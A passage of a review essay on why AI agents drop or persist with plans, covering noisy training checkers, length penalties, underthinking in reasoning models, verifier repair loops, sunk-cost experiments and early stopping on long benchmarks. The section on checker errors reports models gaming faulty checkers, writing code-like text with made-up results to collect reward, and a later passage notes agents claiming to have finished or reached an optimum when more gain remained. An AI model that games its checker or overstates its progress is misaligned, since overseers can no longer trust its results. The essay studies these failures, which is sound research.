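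Jia and colleagues' method, used with a standard training algorithm, raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on five tests from 59.9% to 66.5%. They also tried encouraging more varied answers during the first 500 updates, but this did not raise final accuracy, which suggests that variety alone is not enough.

Reward budgeting could help an agent learn from the rare rollout in which a difficult plan works. But it skips any question where every answer is wrong, so it wouldn't have helped with the failed groups in visual search.

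### Errors in the checker

Researchers have studied noisy rewards in much more detail than early quitting. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a checker's noise with a number, $J$, which is the share of correct solutions the checker accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. A checker that accepts 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.5. Training still works when $J$ is positive, though more slowly. The model learns nothing when $J$ is zero and gets worse when $J$ is negative.

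Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and find that random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower the final result when training time is limited. In one study they cite, experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves $J$ at 0.2. The model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without noise.

The same measure applies to the earlier example of a refactoring that breaks tests before it helps. Suppose the reward after each step depends on whether all the tests pass, and that a sound refactoring passes 10% of these early checks while leaving the code alone passes 95%. As a test of which plan is better, the check has a $J$ of −0.85, so training would steer the agent away from refactoring.

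No study in the review tests when an agent should persist with a plan despite short-term negative feedback. The closest study, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), built predictable errors into a checker for arithmetic problems. In one experiment, the checker rejected correct answers that used a common formatting symbol. The models stopped using the symbol and then learned the arithmetic almost as well as with a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi report that when a checker rejected correct answers written in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese.

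Avoiding what the checker rejected did little harm in these cases, because another format or language worked equally well. A coding agent whose checker rejected every half-finished refactoring would presumably also learn to avoid refactoring, but it might have no equally good alternative.

Accepting wrong answers did more damage than rejecting correct ones. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", a model learned to write code-like text with made-up results, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a perfect checker. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model simply began its answers with that word and reached 64.3%. The review concludes that a model's ability to find and exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

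It is unclear how far these findings apply to long tasks. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models to write code while randomly reversing some test results, with new errors each time a question came up. It notes that this does not represent a checker that repeatedly makes the same mistake. Such a checker could penalise the same stage of a plan every time. Gupta and Joshi found no training experiments on checkers for agents or long tasks.

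### Length penalties and time limits

A length penalty directly rewards a model for finishing sooner. *Kevin* (2025) trained a model to write programs for graphics processors. When the researchers added a length penalty, the model's responses shrank until, after ten updates, it stopped writing any reasoning before its answer. Its reward also collapsed. This was a single run, and the researchers measured how much the model wrote, not whether it dropped a plan it should have kept.

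*DLER* (2025) helps explain how such a penalty can go too far. It trained models to solve problems within a token limit. Early in training, about half the questions gave no useful signal, so the model learned mainly from easy questions that it could answer briefly. Its answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000. When the researchers filtered the questions to give a more balanced signal, the model first shortened its answers, then lengthened them to use the full limit. The penalty was the same in both cases, so the excessive shortening came from the mix of questions the model learned from.

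The effect also depends on what the model can already do. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) applied the same length penalty to two versions of a model. The version with 50,000 steps of earlier training became both accurate and quick. Training failed for the version with only 5,000 steps, because it had not learned to solve the problem in a medium-length answer. A length penalty is therefore riskiest for an agent that can so far succeed only by the slow method.

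*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) comes closest to testing whether short-sighted training makes agents quit early. It varied how many turns agents could take while learning to use websites. An agent trained with a small limit often stopped too early in later tests, even with many more turns available. Agents trained with a limit of 20 turns learned more slowly, because it was harder to tell which of their actions had mattered, but they used more turns and eventually became more robust. They did better in a complex content-management system, where they had to explore, and about the same on a simpler discussion site.

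This is good evidence that a short training limit can make an agent stop early. But the agents learned by imitating their own successful attempts, and under a short limit every successful attempt is short. They may have copied that length without learning to value immediate results over later ones.

None of these experiments isolates myopic reward as the cause of early quitting. Heavy discounting is also an unlikely explanation for most language models, since *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers commonly set the discount factor to 1. A clean test would train copies of one model on the same tasks with the same number of turns, and change only how much each step's reward depends on later results. It would then compare the copies on tasks where the best plan loses points at first and on tasks where the plan has failed, to find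 out whether they differ in judgment or only in how long they carry on.

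## Controlled tests of models that drop or keep a line of work

An agent that solves few tasks may be quitting too early, persisting too long or lacking skill, and the training experiments rarely show which. Researchers have also tested trained models on single decisions, such as whether to drop an idea, give up a disputed answer or put more money into a failing project. These tests are artificial, but the experimenters often know which decision was right.

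### Abandoning good ideas

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and the text often jumps from one approach to another. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term underthinking for a model's habit of leaving a promising line of thought before finishing it. The paper tested QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on difficult mathematics and science questions. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, wrong answers were more than three times as long as right ones and switched approach more than five times as often.

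To find out whether the models were dropping good ideas, the researchers split each response into thoughts. A language model searched for phrases such as "alternatively" and decided which marked a real change of approach. Two other models then read each thought alongside the problem and the correct answer, and rated their confidence that the thought could lead to that answer. A thought counted as correct if either model gave it the top rating. More than 70% of wrong answers contained at least one correct thought.

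The underthinking score measures how much of each wrong answer came after its first correct thought:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{c_1}{t_1} + \frac{c_2}{t_2} + \dots + \frac{c_n}{t_n}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers, $t_i$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens, and $c_i$ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. If an answer has no correct thought, $c_i$ equals $t_i$ and the answer scores 0. In one example, QwQ identified two equations as ellipses within 411 tokens, which could have led to the solution. It then produced 24 more thoughts and ended with a guess after 7,681 tokens, so this answer scores $1 - 411/7681 \approx 0.95$.

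A stronger model doesn't always have a lower score. DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than QwQ in two mathematics tests, but its score was lower in only one. On the AIME problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.37 and QwQ 0.65. On the hardest problems in the other test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.65 and QwQ 0.58.

### Whether switching causes the errors

The 70% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In a check on 90 thoughts, the two judging models judged about 18% of the wrong ones correct. If such mistakes were independent, a response with six wrong thoughts and no correct ones would have a 70% chance of containing at least one judged correct. The judging models also knew the answer, so they could recognise a correct route when the reasoning model had no way to. Leaving that route would not be premature abandonment, which depends on what the agent could know at the time.

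Hard problems may cause both the switching and the errors. A model that doesn't understand a problem might try many approaches and fail with all of them. Wang and colleagues found that models switch more on harder problems, so the correlation between switching and wrong answers doesn't show that switching causes the errors.

They also ran a controlled experiment. During the first 600 tokens of each thought, they made words such as "alternatively" at least 20 times less likely relative to other words, and left the model otherwise unchanged. The table shows the results on the 2024 AIME problems.

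| Model | Switching words per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1 → 13.9 | 38.3% → 44.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 8.2 → 4.5 | 61.4% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.8 → 5.7 | 73.8% → 74.8% |

Accuracy rose in all three cases, so switching probably causes some errors. But the penalty removed only about 9% of QwQ's errors and 4% of DeepSeek-R1's, and the model whose switching fell most gained least, though it also had the least room to improve. Difficulty therefore probably explains much of the original correlation. The penalty may understate the harm from switching, though, because it discourages useful switches too. When the prompt told DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea, its accuracy fell slightly, to 72.4%.

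### Staying only with promising ideas

A more selective remedy would keep the model on good ideas while letting it drop bad ones. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used software that detects phrases that signal a switch to a new thought as the model writes. When one appears, a separate model scores the thought the reasoning model is leaving. If the score is high, the software returns to the end of that thought and inserts a sentence encouraging the model to explore it further.

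SmartSwitch raised the accuracy of five models on the 2025 AIME problems by 10 to 23 points. The paper describes each result as an average over 32 attempts. However, all ten SmartSwitch scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems equal a whole number of problems out of 30, which would be very unlikely for such averages. If the scores come from single attempts, a gain of 10 points is only three problems. Some of the gain may also come from the scoring model's knowledge of mathematics, which the reasoning model would not have by itself.

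In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge for themselves whether to keep or drop a line of thought. They took a thought the model had abandoned, suppressed words such as "wait" and "however", and had the model continue to an answer. If the answer was correct, they trained the model to prefer that continuation to the original text, in which it had switched to another thought.

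This is a better test of a promising thought than a rating from a judge who knows the answer, because it shows that the model could finish the thought. But it doesn't show that continuing was better than switching, since the model might solve an easy problem from almost any starting point.

Across four models, training raised average accuracy by 1.9 to 4.0 points and shortened responses by 19% to 35%. The models trained only on mathematics problems but also improved on programming tasks. When Peng and colleagues retested the simple penalty on switching words, it raised average accuracy by only 0.05 to 1.75 points. For one model, accuracy on the AIME problems fell from 62.1% to 58.3%.

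To check whether training a model to persist made it worse at leaving bad ideas, the researchers collected problems where the original model's first thought was wrong and made both the original and trained versions continue from that thought. The smallest model recovered 13.2% of the time before training and 20.3% after, while a larger one went from 23.5% to 26.6%. In this test, the training reduced switching without making the models worse at recovering from a wrong first thought. Both trained models still failed on more than 70% of these problems.

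On some tasks, a model has little reason to persist with unaided reasoning. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested models on puzzles that required tracking an exact arrangement through a series of moves. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves, 34% of those that needed 30, and under 10% of those that needed more than 50. Prompts that encouraged longer reasoning raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. Twelve models scored between 17% and 42% with written reasoning alone, and between 76% and 94% with tools that could do the tracking. A model that has such a tool should switch to it early, even if its reasoning so far is correct.

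### Repairing correct work

A critic can also lead an agent to drop correct work. Many agents send each plan to a verifier, often another language model, and revise the plan when the verifier objects. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe this loop with four probabilities:

- $\rho_0$: the verifier accepts a wrong plan
- $\rho_1$: the verifier rejects a correct plan
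- $\alpha$: a repair makes a wrong plan correct
- $\beta$: a repair makes a correct plan wrong

If the current plan is correct with probability $b$, one more repair changes that probability by

$$G = (1-b)\,\alpha - b\,\beta$$

on average. The agent should therefore repair the plan only if $b$ is below $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The verifier's error rates don't affect this threshold, but they determine how far each verdict should move $b$.

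Suppose a plan has a 70% chance of being correct, repairs fix 30% of wrong plans and damage 60% of correct ones, and the verifier misjudges 30% of correct plans and 30% of wrong ones. The agent should attempt a repair only if the chance that the plan is correct is below 1/3. One rejection lowers that chance to 50%, so the agent should keep the plan. A second independent rejection lowers it to 30%, so the agent should attempt a repair. If repairs damaged only 10% of correct plans, the threshold would be 75%, and the agent should attempt a repair before the verifier checks the plan.

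The paper's method, VRR-Stop, collects eight verdicts on each plan. It estimates the four probabilities from earlier verdicts and up to 300 repairs with known results. The main experiment used school mathematics problems, a small model, and prompts that the researchers mismatched to make repairs harmful.

| Rule | Correct at the end | Average repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Never repair | 70.0% | 0 |
| Repair until most verdicts accept | 69.0% | 0.92 |
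| Always repair five times | 11.6% | 5 |
| VRR-Stop | 72.2% | 0.72 |

VRR-Stop finished 60.6 points ahead of a rule that always makes five repairs, but that rule revises a plan even when all eight verdicts accept it. VRR-Stop's lead over never repairing was small enough to be due to chance. Under favourable conditions, always making five repairs raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%, and VRR-Stop reached 84.5%. How many repairs an agent should make therefore depends heavily on how well it repairs plans.

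The method fails when the verifier can barely distinguish good plans from bad. With one Llama model, $J$ (the measure of verifier quality used in the training experiments) was only 0.03. VRR-Stop ended with 22.3% of plans correct, compared with 80.3% if no repairs had been made. A more cautious rule, which replaces a plan only if the new one wins at least five more of the eight votes than the old one, ended with 79.3% correct.

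VRR-Stop also looks only one repair ahead, like the myopic agent in the bandit model. It ignores the chance to repair again if the next result is bad, so it may stop too early when several imperfect repairs would eventually succeed.

### Changing an answer under criticism

In a verification loop, the software often decides when to revise. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested how models make that decision themselves. They asked a model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave it the answer and accuracy rate of a fictional adviser, described as another language model, and let it change its choice. Because they had invented the adviser, they could vary both its answer and its stated accuracy.

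The researchers also varied whether the model was shown its first answer. Gemma 3 12B, the main model they tested, changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was shown and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the answer was shown and the adviser gave no opinion, the model never changed it.

This doesn't show that 13.1% was too low, because keeping the answer is sensible when there is no new information, and some changes in the hidden condition were random variation between two attempts at the same question. The stronger evidence of bias is that seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it, though the display contained no new evidence that the answer was right.

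The model also gave too much weight to opposing advice relative to supporting advice. Kumaran and colleagues found this by comparing its confidence with what Bayes' rule prescribes. For example, if the model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. If the adviser agrees, its confidence should rise to 90%. GPT-4o and o1-preview also showed both biases.

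### Money for a failing division

In the 1970s the organisational psychologist Barry Staw devised an investment task that shows how people escalate their commitment to a failing decision. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran versions of it 6,500 times with OpenAI's o4-mini. In the basic version, the model plays a financial executive who gives \$10 million to one of a company's two divisions. Five years later it learns how that division has done and splits another \$20 million between the two. In half the trials, a predecessor made the first investment instead.

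The table shows how much of the \$20 million the model gave to the division that received the first investment.

| Who chose the division | After poor results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | \$4.65 million | \$14.41 million |
| A predecessor | \$5.18 million | \$14.19 million |

Staw's participants invested most when their own choice had turned out badly, whereas o4-mini invested least in that situation. Barkett and colleagues describe this as rational divestment, but the task doesn't specify what each division will earn from new research, so the best split is unknown. The comparison still shows that responsibility for the first investment didn't make the model give the failing division more.

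In another version, the model advised an executive who had made the first investment. It never supported his plan to put more money into a failing division. But it supported moving money away from a recovering division 86% of the time and away from a failing one only 13% of the time. Sensible advice would follow the opposite pattern, so either the model advised badly or the scoring has an error.

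Two copies of the model then discussed a failing investment over three rounds of messages. The pair escalated in 46.2% of trials when one copy made the decision and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when they decided together as equals.

This result would be worrying for teams of agents, but the published figures are inconsistent. The paper reports that the average share of money going to one division was 0.462 in the first group and 0.992 in the second, which are identical to the escalation rates. It also reports an average of 0.487 over all trials, but the groups were almost equal in size, so the overall average should be about 0.73. The 99.2% figure needs replication before anyone relies on it.

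### Sunk cost or role-play

The last version put the model under heavy personal pressure by having it play an executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. His stock options depended on the division, his reputation and job were at risk, and he was getting divorced while paying for a child's college education. When asked to split \$50 million, the model gave the declining division 69% on average, and at least 60% in 97% of the 2,000 trials.

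This test can't distinguish a sunk-cost effect from role-play. The executive's stock options give him a future benefit from supporting the division, and protecting his reputation may be another, so a selfish executive might make the same choice even if the company had never spent anything on it. The model may also have inferred that such a man would defend his life's work and written what he would do. The prompt described him as a leader confronting sunk costs.

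A test of sunk cost would keep the character and his incentives the same and change only how much the company had already spent. The high-pressure study had no such comparison. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases using paired prompts of this kind, which differ only in the element that should trigger a bias.

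*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) provides some evidence for role-play. Bose ran classic psychology experiments on language models, varying whether the prompt named the experiment and whether it used the textbook scenario or an invented one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B showed no sunk cost effect. In a conformity experiment, however, it followed a group's obviously wrong answer 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the study, and never when it didn't. Adding one sentence about the model's personality weakened, removed or reversed several effects.

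Bose notes that the model may simply have treated the personality sentence as an instruction. The study also used a different model from o4-mini, so it can't prove what happened in the investment task. But if a label or a sentence can change a model's behaviour this much, a detailed life story could plausibly do the same. Models also don't reliably persist the way people do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) repeated a task designed to show people staying with goals too long, and most models differed from the human average.

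A company would lose the same money whether its agent was honouring sunk costs or playing a character set by its prompt, but the fix would differ. If the character is the cause, the company should remove it, and hiding the spending records would achieve little.

### Finding another way

An agent may know that its plan has failed and still be unable to find a better one. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave agents 830 questions to answer by searching through 4,450 database-query functions and calling the ones they needed. Each question had at least two separate solutions. The researchers disabled the first suitable function an agent tried and returned an error message instructing the agent to try another.

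GPT-4o answered 60.5% of questions correctly when every function worked and 38.4% when its first choice of function failed. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 71.4% to 41.1%. The five main models each lost between 37% and 45% of their original accuracy.

These agents failed mainly because they didn't find the right function, not because they were stubborn. In 53% to 66% of failures, the function never appeared in the agent's search results. In another 12% to 26%, it appeared but the agent never used it. One model, Qwen 2.5, lost little accuracy when it had only three functions to choose from and didn't have to search. The agents mainly needed better ways of finding alternatives, and an instruction to give up sooner would not have helped.

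The study also included questions that no available function could answer. Llama 3.3 gave up fairly readily, whereas Qwen 2.5 usually kept trying. The two models had similar accuracy on the solvable questions, so that accuracy doesn't show whether a model will recognise an impossible one. All these models are now old, and the main tests didn't include reasoning models, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

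### Mistaken directions that persist

Agents can also keep a mistaken plan because they never recognise the mistake. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) defines premature commitment as settling on one reading of a task so early that the agent no longer makes useful revisions. The agent's work may still look coherent because every later step fits the first reading.

In *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how long such errors last. They planted misleading content in documents that agents had to assess, then recorded when feedback corrected the resulting plans. The first round of feedback corrected 46% of the mistaken directions. The second corrected 13% of those that remained, and the third corrected 7% of the rest. About 44% of the mistaken directions remained and affected the final decision.

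The rate of correction can fall because the first round removes the easiest mistakes, so a falling rate doesn't by itself show that agents become attached to their plans. Zang and colleagues therefore varied what the agent could see. When it saw only the task and the most recent round, the mistaken direction affected 30.7% of final decisions. When it saw the full history, but with neutral text in place of earlier passages that supported the mistake, the figure was 27.2%. Those earlier passages therefore made the mistake more likely to persist.

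The timing of the misleading content also mattered. When it first appeared after three rounds of planning, it affected only 29.9% of decisions, even though the agent then had as many rounds of feedback as in the other cases. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) similarly warns that altering an agent's work history could steer it towards wrong answers.

An agent might therefore benefit from occasionally assessing its plan without seeing its earlier arguments. It would still need its record of finished work and of the evidence behind the plan.

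### How one model can err both ways

In the latitude experiment, the same model was overconfident in an answer it could see and too responsive to opposing advice. A simple calculation shows how these two biases can make a model stubborn in one case and too yielding in another. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, so the odds are 4 to 1 in its favour. If an adviser with accuracy $a$ disagrees, the model should divide those odds by $a/(1-a)$. Suppose it instead triples the odds because it can see the answer is its own, then counts the advice twice, dividing by $(a/(1-a))^2$. The sizes of both biases are invented.

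| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence it should have | Confidence it has |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 84% |
| 75% | 57% | 57% |
| 90% | 31% | 13% |

This model updates too little on weak opposing evidence and too much on strong opposing evidence. An agent with the same biases might keep a bad plan through a long series of slightly disappointing results, then drop a good one after a single confident objection. That would fit the findings that planted mistakes persist and that false criticism does damage, but those studies used different models and tasks, so the connection is a conjecture.

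The effort of switching probably also affects whether a model drops a line of work. A reasoning model can begin a new approach with one word, without finishing the old one, whereas an agent in *Hell or High Water* had to find a replacement among thousands of functions. Any role the prompt assigns also has an effect, and so does training, since Llama and Qwen behaved so differently on the impossible questions.

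A general instruction to persist would therefore correct some errors and worsen others. Telling the model how reliable its critic is may not be enough. Kumaran and colleagues stated the adviser's accuracy in every prompt, and the models still overweighted its objections. It may be safer for the software around an agent to combine the verdicts, as VRR-Stop does, provided someone has measured how often the verifier and the repairs go wrong.

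## Records of long agent runs

In a controlled test, the experimenter decides when the agent must choose whether to persist with its plan. On a long task, the agent makes many of these choices unprompted, so judging them requires a record of the run.

Early comparisons relied on anecdotes. FutureSearch's *Deep Research* (2025) described two web research agents answering questions with known answers. Asked for the original source of a figure about cybersecurity jobs, OpenAI's agent failed to read an interactive map, gave up and cited the claim as its own source, while Perplexity's agent kept looking and found the right company. On a question about excess deaths in Britain, Perplexity's agent ran variants of the same search six times, kept finding the same four or five pages and never opened the data behind them. Both questions were hand-picked, but larger collections of runs also contain agents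 that give up too early and agents that repeat a failing search.

### When agents stop

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed runs from two benchmarks. AutoLab has 36 research-engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. Seven models attempted each task three times, which produced 665 complete records. FrontierSWE has 34 software tasks with a limit of 20 hours, and its public data cover 1,517 runs by nine models. Most detailed analyses in the paper use the 724 FrontierSWE runs that have a full history of grades. Both benchmarks grade work as the agent submits it and keep the best result.

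Agents ended 66% of the AutoLab runs themselves, at a median of 32% of the time budget. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the limit, at a median of 53%. FrontierSWE doesn't record why a run ended, but almost all of the runs that ended early did so soon after a submission.

Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, and their current score had no detectable effect on the chance of stopping. On AutoLab, the last submission before a stop set a new best score 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the other submissions in the same runs. The figures for FrontierSWE were 30% and 44%.

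In their final messages, 87% of the AutoLab agents that stopped claimed to have finished, and only 3% mentioned the time. About a quarter claimed to have reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or diminishing returns. For 24% of these agents, another run by the same model got a better result, compared with 46% of the agents that made other completion claims, so the claim was some evidence that little improvement remained. About 11% of the stops were not decisions. In some, the agent announced its next step and then its turn ended.

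### What a dry spell predicts

Zheng and colleagues studied when a stalled run still has value by comparing runs by the same model on the same task at the same point in the time budget. This holds task difficulty and model ability fixed, so any difference comes from how each run has gone so far.

The analysis covered how long each run had gone without a new best score and the run's headroom, $g = R - B$, where $B$ is the run's best score and $R$ is the reference level for the task. Comparing the headroom of two runs on the same task doesn't require a value for $R$. Both runs have the same $R$, so a run whose best score is 10 points lower has 10 points more headroom.

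The longer a run had gone without a new best, the less likely it was to reach one in the next step. Each time that period doubled, the odds fell by about 8% on AutoLab, where the effect could be due to chance, and by 26% on FrontierSWE. For example, a FrontierSWE run with a 10% chance of a new best after one hour without one would have about a 6% chance after four hours.

However, a dry spell had no detectable effect on the size of the next improvement, which depended on how much room the run had left to improve. When a run that was 10 points behind next set a new best, it improved by 6.5 points more than a level run on AutoLab and 8.7 points more on FrontierSWE. Over the next tenth of the time budget, it gained 2.4 points more on AutoLab and 3.0 more on FrontierSWE. Part of this difference comes from runs that had barely scored and then got something working. Among runs that already had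 at least 5 points, the extra gain was about half as large.

In one example, two runs by the same model had each gone about a tenth of the time budget without improving. The run at 65 points gained another 22.7 before it ended, and the run at 91 gained 1.0. A rule that stops any run after that long without improvement would have stopped both.

This does not contradict the exponential bandit, where a long wait without success is the reason to quit. In that model every success is worth the same, so the agent can learn from the wait only how likely a success is. On these benchmarks the size of the next improvement also varies, and the agent can learn little about it from the length of the wait.

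### Matched runs that continued

Zheng and colleagues estimated what agents that stopped early would have gained by continuing, using other runs by the same model on the same task. For each run that ended early, they took the runs that were still going when it stopped and had scores within 5 points of its own. By the deadline, those runs had gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE.

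Nobody had assigned the matched runs to continue, though, so an agent may have carried on because it had an untried idea, while the one that stopped may have had none left. When the researchers also matched AutoLab runs on their recent gains and the time since their last improvement, the further gain was 8.4 points, so those two differences don't explain the result. This matching still can't account for differences in the ideas each agent had.

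A better test would be to make the same agent continue when it tries to stop. Zheng and colleagues cite one small example, from a benchmark called Infrathon, where doing this raised scores by 7% to 25% in three selected runs.

A gain of 4.8 points also doesn't prove that every stop was premature. On a two-hour AutoLab task, an agent that stops at the median point leaves about 80 minutes unused. The benchmark doesn't penalize agents for using that time, so the agent loses points without gaining anything by stopping. A company paying for the computation might reasonably prefer that the agent stop.

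### Why headroom usually decides

A stopping model makes the trade-off precise. Time passes in steps, and each step costs $c$ points. Let $\pi(x)$ be the chance that the next step brings a new best when the last one came $x$ steps ago. This chance never rises as the dry spell gets longer or the run gets older. Let $\mu(g)$ be the expected size of the improvement at headroom $g$, which never falls as headroom grows. The next step pays for itself if

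$$\pi(x)\,\mu(g) > c$$

Suppose a step is worth taking only if its expected gain is more than 1 point, and an improvement closes half the headroom on average. The chance of a new best is 20% just after an improvement and 10% after a long stretch without one. The next step is then worth taking if the headroom is above 10 points in the first case and above 20 points in the second.

If headroom is 10 points or less, the agent should stop even if it has just improved. The chance of a new best is highest right after an improvement, and headroom can only shrink because the best score never falls. If headroom is above 20 points, the agent should continue even in a long dry spell. If headroom is between 10 and 20 points, the agent should continue if it has just improved. Zheng and colleagues' proposition does not settle whether the agent should continue after a long dry spell in this range. The next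 step is then expected to lose points, but a new best would end the dry spell and make another improvement more likely.

The length of the dry spell can therefore change the decision only when headroom falls within a certain range. In an analysis that estimated gains from other models' runs and looked only one step ahead, accounting for the dry spell left the decision unchanged at 80% of steps on AutoLab and 72% on FrontierSWE.

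### Replaying the runs under different rules

The records include intermediate grades, so Zheng and colleagues could calculate what a run would have scored if it had been stopped earlier. They simulated a restart by switching to another recorded run by the same model on the same task. The table shows how several rules changed the final score.

| Rule | Compared with | AutoLab | FrontierSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
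| Start a fresh run when the agent quits | A single run | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| Also restart after a dry spell of 20% of the time budget | Restarting only when the agent quits | −4.6 | −11.5 |
| Replace a working run at 10% of the time budget | Letting it continue | −5.8 | −5.1 |
| Restart on quitting, but keep the last result instead of the best | A single run | −7.7 | −8.6 |

Restarting an agent after it quits gains points mostly by using leftover time. This gain isn't evidence about whether the agent should have kept its plan, because the new run starts over. Restarting during a stretch without new points discards a working run and any progress it had made.

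Some of the loss from restarting on dry spells could be an artefact of the simulations, because each had only three recorded runs to draw on and this rule used them up quickly. But the loss was still 10 points on the FrontierSWE tasks with five recorded runs.

The researchers also tested a controller that measures headroom against the 75th percentile of other models' final scores on the task. At regular intervals, it looks up how much other models' runs gained from a similar position and ends the run if the expected gain per unit of time is too low. If the agent quits by itself, the controller starts a fresh run. It used half the time budget on average and scored 5.9 points more than the best simpler rules on AutoLab and 5.4 more on FrontierSWE. When it used the length of the dry spell instead of headroom, the gains were only 2.6 and 1.2 points.

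On AutoLab, the controller helped DeepSeek V4 Pro most, by 14.2 points, because that model tends to keep working after its productive phase. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which typically stopped after using a fifth of the time budget, gained little from the controller and much more from restarts.

### The need for a reference score

A controller monitoring a single run needs a value for $R$, which is unknown for a new task. When Zheng and colleagues used the highest possible score instead, the gain fell to 2.4 points on AutoLab and to 0.6 on FrontierSWE, where the true gain could be zero. FrontierSWE scores are usually far below the maximum, so nearly every run appears to have plenty of room to improve.

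A reference taken from other models can also be too low. If they all missed the same good approach, or all stopped early, the controller will end a run that could have beaten them. Many projects also have no useful score until late. Sumner's translation of Bun scored zero on its tests while it could not compile, and nobody had done the same job before, so there was no earlier run to use as a reference.

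Continuing is also safer on these benchmarks than on a live system, because later mistakes can't lower the result.

### Recognising failure late

Zheng and colleagues studied tasks where an agent can nearly always raise its score a little more. On tasks that end in either success or failure, agents often continue for too long. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell when a task is beyond their budget, using box-pushing puzzles, questions requiring web searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse business.

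The researchers first let each of five models work without a limit and recorded the whole run. They then replayed the record to the same model up to each turn, told it how much it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. They asked afterwards because estimating during the run would have used more tokens.

In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the models underestimated the resources still needed more often than they overestimated them. On runs that eventually failed, the models still judged the task feasible in more than 70% of their answers after the agent had used 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth.

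The researchers counted "feasible" as wrong whenever the run later failed. This makes the models look somewhat worse than they were, because a run that failed may have had a fair chance halfway through. A model that estimated a 60% chance of success had no way to report it. The models' low estimates of cost are better evidence of optimism, because a model could have given a higher or wider range.

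Lin and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if each run had ended the first time the model answered "impossible".

| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms per turn in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 39% | 4.9% |
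| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28% | 2.2% |

The rule lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If 40 of 100 runs fail and each failed run uses 100,000 tokens, halving the tokens used by failed runs saves 2 million. If the rule also turns three successes into failures, it saves about 670,000 tokens per lost success, and is worthwhile if a success is worth less than that. The reported savings leave out the tokens used to ask the model at every turn, which also have to be subtracted.

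The savings are surprisingly large if models detect failure only in the last fifth of a run. This may be because the rule acts on the first "impossible", even if the model would have reversed that judgement a turn later. Long runs also contribute more tokens to the total.

Training improved predictions of whether a run would succeed much more than estimates of its cost. A small model's accuracy at predicting success on puzzle runs rose from 25.5% to about 90%. After further training, its estimated ranges contained the true cost only 47% of the time. Models trained on one type of task kept at most about a third of their score when tested on another.

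### How one agent can make both errors

An agent that overrates its own work could quit open-ended tasks too early and also spend too long on hopeless pass-or-fail ones. On an open-ended task, it always has something to submit, so it may stop at its first decent version if it thinks that version is close to the best possible. On a pass-or-fail task, it has nothing acceptable to submit until it succeeds. If it keeps thinking the solution is one more attempt away, it continues until the budget runs out.

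Gemini 3.1 Pro fits this account. It was among the earliest models to stop on AutoLab, and its estimates of remaining costs were among the most optimistic in Lin and colleagues' study. The explanation is a conjecture, though, because this is only one model and the studies differ in many other ways.

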